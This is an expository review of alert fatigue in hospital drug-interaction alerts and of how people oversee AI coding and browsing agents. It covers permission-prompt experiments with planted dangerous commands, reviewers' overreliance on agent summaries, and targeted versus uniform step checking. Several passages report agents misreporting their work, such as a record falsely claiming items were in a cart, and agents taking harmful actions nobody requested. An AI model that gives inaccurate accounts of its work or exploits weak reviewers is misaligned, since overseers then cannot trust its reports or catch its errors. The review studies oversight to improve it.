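A second reviewer can catch some of the mistakes people make when they override alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. If the same rates held for all of the roughly 34,000 overrides, a second review would have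 changed about 860 prescriptions. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner triggered half of the alerts, so correcting a single rule could have saved reviewers much of their time.

### Repetition and workload

Ancker and colleagues tested two possible reasons clinicians override alerts. Clinicians may receive too much information to pick out the useful alerts, or they may respond less to an alert each time they see it. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

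The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference, although annual counts are a poor measure of how busy a clinician was on a particular afternoon. Drug alerts showed a weaker pattern, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a decline.

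If the 30% figure described cause and effect, extra reminders would soon defeat their purpose. With n reminders per visit, the number accepted would be proportional to

n × 0.7ⁿ

which is highest at three. A clinician who received five reminders would accept fewer in total than one who received two. But the study compared different clinicians, not the same clinicians at different alert rates, and those with more reminders may also have received more irrelevant ones. One result even points the other way, since clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders.

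Repeated alerts did little to help clinicians correct earlier mistakes. After overriding an alert once, clinicians overrode 88% of repeat reminders and 99.9% of repeat drug alerts for the same patient.

Ancker and colleagues found no clear sign that clinicians responded less to new reminders as they grew used to them. Of the six reminders they followed, only one, for flu vaccination, saw acceptance fall after an early peak, probably because patients who came later in the season had already had the vaccine. Six reminders are a small sample, and the researchers cite a trial with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

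Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Some said useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts. Someone who no longer reads alerts may not find them tiring, so reported fatigue is a poor measure of missed danger.

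### When hospitals cut their alerts

Override rates usually fall when a hospital removes irrelevant alerts, but this doesn't show that clinicians have become more attentive. In one before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The same drop could occur without any change in how pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts. If they had accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would accept 70 of the remaining 500. A better test is to measure how many dangerous prescriptions reach patients.

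Prescribing software often isn't designed for intensive care and produces too many alerts, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024). The article describes a trial in which nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in that setting. Among nearly 9,900 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations relative to the number of drugs given (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). The article also reports shorter stays, and better monitoring when staff could not avoid a risky combination.

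Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial. The 12% improvement therefore combines the effect of removing irrelevant alerts in some units with the effect of introducing relevant ones in others. It supports selective alerts but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having fewer alerts.

Hospitals can also keep minor alerts but make them less intrusive, for example by letting only the most serious alerts interrupt the prescriber. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) found that clinicians complied with alerts more often when the software distinguished them by severity.

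*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of ways to reduce preventable harm from drugs, describes two more remedies for alert fatigue. The software can require a reason for overriding a serious alert, or it can learn from a prescriber's past responses which alerts to suppress. The evidence for these options and for tiering comes from single-site studies. Learned suppression may also hide an important warning if the prescriber habitually overrides it.

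### Approving an agent's commands

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how well people review an agent's permission requests. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most risky actions. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

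The published totals also show how often the testers and the classifier caught the same command:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Having them review every command alongside the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who pay this little attention are a poor backup for a classifier, even though they decide independently of it.

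Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and testers who got through more requests may have been less careful from the start. Most of the misses can't be the result of a long session, because testers who had seen few requests still approved about five in six dangerous commands.

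The experiment has several other limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published the results to support a change to that product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (In its earlier test on employees' sessions, with an older classifier, the false-alarm rate was 0.4%.)

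In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic suggests that many users click through without reading, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if 1 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They clearly engage more with plans, but they may reject many simply because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that users are better at spotting danger in plans.

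Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work. A model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

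### Checking an agent's finished work

People who review a finished task have more time and context than people who approve a single command, but they also miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

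In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the agent's record that all three items were in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

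The second study tested three ways of summarising finished tasks. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used for a different set of three tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps without revealing that the agent carried out one of them badly.

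For the third study, the researchers added a checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
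| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is only two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new interface did not help them find more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. The time saving is uncertain in such a small study, and the evidence for higher confidence is only slightly stronger.

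The checklist may have contributed to false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own record, so if the record wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green check mark. Participants also tended to check the parts where an error would be obvious, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Fatigue, habituation, rarity and overreliance

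People use "alert fatigue" for several problems, and cutting alerts would affect each of them differently:

| Problem | What happens | What cutting alerts should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Attention declines with time spent reviewing | Help, whichever alerts go; breaks should help too |
| Habituation | Reviewers respond less to an alert each time they see it | Help if repeats go; changing the alert's appearance may also help |
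| Low prevalence | Reviewers come to expect that an alert is false | Help only if mostly false alarms go |
| Overreliance | Reviewers trust the agent's account or the detector | Help little, and perhaps make unflagged steps seem safer |

Low prevalence can cause misses even when a reviewer is fully alert. Suppose each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger that varies at random, and that dangerous actions score two standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones. To make as few mistakes as possible, the reviewer should reject any action whose score is above

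1 + ½ ln(harmless actions per dangerous action)

where the average harmless action scores zero. The rarer the danger, the stronger the evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting an action:

| What the reviewer sees | Harmless actions per dangerous one | Dangerous actions the reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each | 1 | 84% |
| The strict detector's 17 alerts | 1.4 | 79% |
| The sensitive detector's 109 alerts | 11 | 42% |
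| All 10,000 actions | 999 | Under 1% |

In this model, the strict detector and its reviewer stop an average of 5.5 of the 10 dangerous actions, compared with 3.8 for the sensitive detector and its reviewer. If overreliance instead held v at 50% for both, the sensitive detector and its reviewer would stop more, 4.5 compared with 3.5. An operator therefore needs to know why reviewers miss real alerts before deciding how many alerts to remove.

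The model overestimates how much detectors help, because the harmless actions they flag tend to look dangerous and are harder to tell from dangerous ones. It also assumes that missing a dangerous action is as bad as rejecting a harmless one. A reviewer who considered a miss 100 times worse would catch 44% of dangerous actions even when reviewing all 10,000 actions. Incentives and instructions can therefore change v even if the alerts stay the same.

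Evidence from hospitals and agents suggests different causes. The clinicians' annual workload had no measurable effect, which is some evidence against simple fatigue. The effect of repeated alerts fits a version of the low-prevalence explanation, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may adjust how often they respond to how often responding is useful. In Anthropic's experiment, the low detection rate early in a session could reflect low prevalence, overreliance or a lack of concern about the test environment.

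In the third Magentic-UI study, participants missed 11 of 24 errors with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong and each participant judged only eight, so rare errors or a long series of alerts can't explain the misses. Overreliance is a likely cause, though some of the errors were probably hard to find. Fewer tasks would not have helped much in either case.

An experiment could test whether reviewers miss dangerous actions because they are fatigued or because real alerts are rare. One group would review every alert, a second would review a random half, and a third would review all the real alerts but fewer false alarms. The second group would have half the work but the same share of real alerts as the first. If only the third group caught a larger share of the dangerous actions it saw than the first group did, the rarity of real alerts would be the more likely explanation.

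### What carries over to agents

The case against repeated alerts probably applies to agents too, but repeats are harder to identify. A repeated drug alert for the same patient usually concerns the same risk, whereas an agent's command can have a different effect each time, even with the same wording. For example, uploading code may be routine if it goes to a team's private repository but a serious leak if the repository is public. A system that remembers approvals should therefore compare what the action would affect, not only the text of the command.

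Users may cut unnecessary alerts themselves if a product doesn't. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting some shell commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users who switch off the checks never see a dangerous request, whereas a hospital that keeps every alert can at least record the overrides.

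The finding that most overrides are appropriate may not apply to people who supervise AI agents. Clinicians often have information about a patient that the software lacks, such as that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. People who supervise an agent know what they want, but they may not know which files a command would delete or where the agent got an account number. Their approvals deserve less trust than clinicians' overrides unless the approval request includes those facts.

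In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. Their position paper doesn't measure this effect in agent users. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, tired reviewers may teach the agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

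They propose planting known errors among an agent's requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Unlike approval rates, this measures v directly. The estimate is rough with few tests. If a reviewer catches five of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. Planting errors may also improve detection by making errors less rare among the alerts. Adding ten to the sensitive detector's 109 alerts would raise the share that deserve rejection from 8% to 16%, and in the model above, v would rise from 42% to 57%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to evaluate staff.

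They also recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes at once. This reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer see how the changes fit together, but it suits only changes the agent can still undo.

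## Targeted and uniform checking compared at equal cost

A checking policy uses tokens, money, reviewers' time and elapsed time, and it can concentrate them on a few steps or spread them over the whole run. A fair comparison gives every policy the same budget, but the result can depend on which of these resources the budget measures. Three votes taken in parallel use three times the tokens of one vote but hardly any more elapsed time. A false alarm may take a few hundred tokens to raise and two minutes of a reviewer's time to dismiss. The budget also has to cover the trigger, since a model that reads every step to decide which ones need a check uses tokens on all of them.

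### Five policies with one budget

In the invented table of 1,000 steps, 50 steps were wrong, and the trigger flagged 100 steps, 30 of them wrong. The comparison assumes that a full check repairs 80% of errors, that the budget covers either 100 full checks or 1,000 lighter ones that each use a tenth as much, and, for simplicity, that the trigger uses none of the budget.

| Policy | Steps checked | Errors repaired |
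|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 |
| Full checks at random | 100 | 4 |
| Full checks where the trigger fires | 100 | 24 |
| Full checks by a trigger that knows the errors | 50 | 40 |
| Cheap checks everywhere | 1,000 | 50 × the cheap check's repair rate |

The gap between random checks and no checks measures the average effect of checking a step, which is negative if checks overturn enough correct steps. The gap between triggered and random checks, here 20 errors, measures the benefit of using the trigger to choose which steps to check. A perfect trigger would lead to 16 more repairs, which is the most a better signal could add. Lightweight checks at every step repair more errors than triggered checks if they fix over 48% of the errors, but they also run on 950 correct steps and could overturn some of them, while triggered checks run on only 70 correct steps.

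A fair comparison should let the policy without checks use the same budget for longer reasoning, a larger model or a second attempt. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), checking only doubtful answers to mathematics problems worked better than checking every answer. Checking them all turned some right answers into wrong ones. But when total tokens are counted, letting the model reason for longer from the start could still be the better option.

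Researchers can match token use by cutting back the method that uses more. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* does this for a system that checks simulated websites built for training agents. When limited to one round of targeted re-checks, the system used about as many tokens as a single verifier, and 87.4% of tasks were feasible, compared with 70.4% for the single verifier. A random comparison arm is also simple to build. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), an agent writes notes after each failed attempt, and a random draw decides whether it sees them on the next one. Changing the odds covers the full range from never showing the notes to always showing them.

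Many papers still compare their trigger only with constant checking. They usually aim to use fewer resources than constant checking does, and a baseline that checks random steps at the same rate needs about as much computation as the method itself, plus repeated runs to average out chance variation. Without that baseline, the papers credit the trigger with any benefit that comes merely from checking less often.

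### A critic called at ambiguous steps

Park and colleagues tested selective checking with SAG, an agent that can ask a second model, the critic, which action to take. It works in environments that list the allowed actions at each step, such as "go to shelf 1". SAG decides whether to call the critic as follows:

1. The agent writes its reasoning, and the system computes the average log-probability per token that the agent gives to each allowed action.
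2. The system rescales these scores into a distribution q that sums to 1.
3. It divides the entropy of q by the highest possible entropy for that number of actions, which gives a value between 0 and 1.
4. It adds 1 if the top two actions are nearly tied, meaning that the first is less than about 1.22 times as likely as the second.
5. If the total is above 0.4, the critic suggests an action and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent takes its own top action.

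SAG therefore always calls the critic when actions are nearly tied. With two allowed actions, it calls the critic unless one has a probability of at least about 92%. With 20 actions, about 78% is enough to skip the critic if the other actions share the rest equally.

The assumption that q gives each action's probability of being correct may fail because of how SAG computes q, as well as because of confidently wrong steps. An action of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a 6% chance of being written, but averaging over its tokens gives it a score of 0.5 before rescaling. So q isn't even the agent's own probability of choosing each action.

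Park and colleagues checked the score against a rule-based program in 178 situations from one of their environments. The agent's top action differed from the program's in 18% of situations in the lowest quarter of scores and 45% of those in the highest quarter. These counts imply an AUROC of about 0.64. The score seems to rank steps better than chance but not to be a reliable probability, though disagreement with the program isn't always an error.

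The main tests covered 134 household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), 100 instruction-following tasks in a grid world (BabyAI-Text) and 200 purchases in a simulated shop (WebShop). The baselines were an agent without a critic, four methods that add deliberation, such as debate between models, and two that use a critic throughout. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SAG beat all seven baselines. SAG also fine-tunes the agent on its own successful runs during the test, so the next table includes baselines with the same fine-tuning. It shows success rates and tokens per run.

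| Policy | Household | Grid world | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, with fine-tuning | 30.2% (57,000) | 40.8% (56,000) | 15.3% (12,000) |
| LAC, an existing always-on critic, with fine-tuning | 74.2% (341,000) | 67.2% (438,000) | 32.1% (84,000) |
| SAG's critic at every step | 74.8% (273,000) | 69.6% (377,000) | 33.2% (57,000) |
| SAG | 78.3% (56,000) | 70.0% (78,000) | 37.0% (9,000) |

SAG did at least as well as constant criticism with about a fifth of the tokens or less, so a larger budget for SAG would be very unlikely to reverse the result. Its 3.5-point lead in success rate is less certain, because the standard error of that gap on 134 tasks is roughly five points. SAG must also score every allowed action at every step, and a token count may not fully reflect that work.

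Fine-tuning accounts for little of SAG's improvement over the agent alone. Without fine-tuning, SAG completed 72.3% of the household tasks with three critic calls per run, while the agent alone completed 24.6%.

The published results don't include a comparison with three critic calls at random steps, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on the ambiguity score. Random calls might achieve much of the same gain, because the household critic is instructed to look for loops, and if an agent keeps opening the same cabinet, the critic can correct it at any of a dozen steps.

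An agent twice the size of SAG's, with no critic, completed 77.2% of the household tasks, about the same as SAG, but only 53.3% in the grid world and 18.9% in the shop. In the grid world with 32-billion-parameter models, constant criticism beat SAG, 86.2% to 82.8%. That success rate and its token count are identical to those in the household row, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

### A vote on every step

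*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best argument for uniform checking. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the previous move, the current position and a strategy to follow, and returns the next move and the resulting position.

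MAKER keeps sampling answers for a move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree (the worst case), then

P(the right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 99.9%, close to the accuracy Meyerson and colleagues measured for short answers. A single answer per move would produce about 1,050 errors over the whole puzzle. The chance of a perfect run is about 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER with GPT-4.1 mini and k = 3, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

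Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, so s steps take about

s × k / (2p − 1)

The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. For a 95% chance of a perfect run when p is 99%, k must be 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion. The cost therefore rises slightly faster than the number of steps. The votes on each step can run in parallel, so the running time can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

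A trigger would have to be almost perfect to match uniform checking. If it caught 99% of the 1,050 errors, about ten would remain, and any one of them would make the solution wrong. For a 95% chance of success, it could miss at most about one error in 20,000, even if the checks themselves were perfect. An entropy signal with an AUROC of 0.62, as in *ExpSeek*, falls far short of that.

The puzzle also suits uniform voting unusually well. Almost all its moves are about equally difficult, so there are few weak steps to target. The moves are also easy because the prompt contains the strategy. This matters because adding votes would make an error more likely at any step where the model's most common answer was wrong. Each call includes all the information needed for the move, a program can compare the answers exactly, and rejected answers have no effect outside the system. An agent handling a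 customer's refund has few of these advantages.

The work has to be divided this finely because, if one call made many moves, two answers would match only if every move matched, and the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER still does some targeting, because every step gets at least three votes but only disputed steps get more. If the first three votes agree, the step is settled. If one of them differs, the step needs at least two more. One step needed 18 votes. When each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of four votes is about as reliable as taking a majority of nine, but takes only 4.1 votes on average.

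MAKER also discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and samples replacements. The error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which was more common than it would be if errors were independent. MAKER therefore applies a minimum amount of checking to every move and adds more when votes disagree or an answer is too long or badly formatted. Meyerson and colleagues showed that uniform voting can work over a very long run, but they didn't test a version that votes only on selected moves, so it is unclear whether uniform voting is the cheapest approach.

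### Selective verification in coding agents

Software repair is a more typical agent task. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to score a coding agent's next action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the same model picks one. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.5% to 77.2%. It cost 9% more, with checks on 3.4% of steps.

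When the agent instead compared three possible actions at every step and chose one itself, it solved 75.3% of tasks and cost 3.35 times as much as with no checks. Its runs were 17% shorter, but Zou and colleagues calculate that they would have to be about 66% shorter to offset the added cost of constant self-checking.

The gain from selective checking is about nine tasks in 500, with a standard error of about one percentage point if the reported spreads are standard deviations over three runs. Another version checked 0.45% of steps, or about one step in every five runs, and solved 76.9% of tasks. For those checks to explain the improvement, about one in 14 would have to turn a failed run into a successful one, net of any runs the checks spoiled. Chance probably accounts for part of the improvement. The cost figures also leave out the small model, which scores an action at every step.

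An earlier test by Zou and colleagues comes closer to equal cost. Comparing five actions only in the final phase of a run gave 76.6% success at 1.29 times the basic cost, while comparing them at every fifth step gave 75.0% at 1.39 times. They conclude that it matters which steps are checked. This is plausible, but each figure comes from one pass over the benchmark, and two passes by the same unchecked agent typically differ by about as much as these two results, which are 1.6 points apart. The 1.29 figure also excludes the cost of running the model that identified the phases.

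### A trigger tested against random selection

In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents on simulated customer-service tasks. The agents used models compressed to need fewer computing resources, but the original, uncompressed model could supply the action at a chosen step. The targeted method chose a step if the compressed model's two most likely tokens were close in probability anywhere in its action. The study compared this method with random choice and with choice based on perfect hindsight.

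The researchers measured the effect of each replacement by restoring the run and completing it with and without the new action. Over 1,020 decisions, replacement turned 38 failures into successes and 31 successes into failures, so replacing all of these actions would gain seven successes. Replacing a random fifth would gain between one and two on average, while choosing replacements with perfect hindsight could gain 38.

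The trigger selected more of the decisions that changed the outcome than random selection did. But replacing those decisions sometimes hurt and sometimes helped, and after correction for multiple tests, the trigger's net benefit was not clearly larger than that of random selection. Finding critical steps isn't enough if the check is about as likely to turn a success into a failure as the reverse.

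This was a hard test for any trigger because using the uncompressed model helped little. An action from a second, equally compressed model changed about as many outcomes as one from the uncompressed model. A better check might have produced a clearer gain from the same trigger. Lyu and colleagues recommend comparing any such trigger with random selection on the same budget.

### Results from agent experiments

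The table lists these results alongside two earlier ones, one from LEASH, which hands desktop tasks to a stronger model, and one from ExpSeek, which gives advice to a web-search agent.

| Experiment | Trigger | Compared with | Equal budget? | Result, targeted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, household tasks | Entropy or a near tie between actions | Critic at every step | No, 56,000 and 273,000 tokens | 78.3%, 74.8% |
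| Zou and colleagues, software repairs, MiniMax | Low verifier score | Untrained verifier of the same size at every step | No, 1.09 and 2.26 times the basic cost | 77.2%, 76.4% |
| Same, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Low verifier score | Untrained verifier of the same size at every step | No, 1.13 and 2.03 times | 74.3%, 72.5% |
| Same, MiniMax, earlier test | Final phase of the run | Every fifth step | Roughly, 1.29 and 1.39 times | 76.6%, 75.0% |
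| Lyu and colleagues, customer service | Small gap between top tokens | Random steps | Yes, in number of replacements | No clear difference in net benefit |
| LEASH, desktop tasks, four small models | Hidden states resembling past failures | Random escalation | Nearly, LEASH cost $0.03 to $0.07 more per task | 66.0–73.7%, 55.4–63.3% |
| *ExpSeek*, GAIA questions | High entropy | Advice at every opportunity | No, 128 and 330 seconds | 36.9%, 38.8% |

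Targeted checking usually matches constant checking while using far fewer resources. The evidence that triggers choose better steps to check than random selection does is weaker. LEASH has the largest lead over random selection, but part of that lead came from monitoring after the handover. All these experiments measure resource use in tokens, money, seconds or number of interventions, and none measures how much time human reviewers spend.

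### When to use each policy

Targeted checking helps only when steps differ in difficulty or stakes, as in the 20-step example, where two steps carried most of the risk. In the Towers of Hanoi, the steps are almost alike in both respects, and a single missed error makes the run fail. Uniform checking suits runs like that, as long as the agent gets each step right more often than not.

A compiler or a format check takes so little compute that it can run on every step without a trigger. A much larger model, a human reviewer or a critic that has to read the whole history is usually too expensive to use on every step.

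False corrections are a reason to check less, even when checking uses no extra resources. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an agent made to reflect at every step may approve its own action automatically or replace a correct one. In one test by Zou and colleagues, success fell from 75.5% to about 70% when the agent was told that a verifier would choose among its actions and had to propose varied ones. If a check does about as much harm as good, as in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the operator should improve the check before working on what triggers it.

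Retrying a finished run can work better than either policy when the agent's actions have no lasting effects and a reliable test can identify failures. In Zou and colleagues' data, at least one of three complete MiniMax runs succeeded on 82.2% of tasks, compared with 77.2% for selective checking. An operator with such a test could stop at the first success, which would cost about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as a single run if failed runs aren't longer than successful ones. Without a reliable test, most of the advantage disappears. When the model itself chose among the three runs, the success rate was only 75.9%, at 3.5 times the cost.
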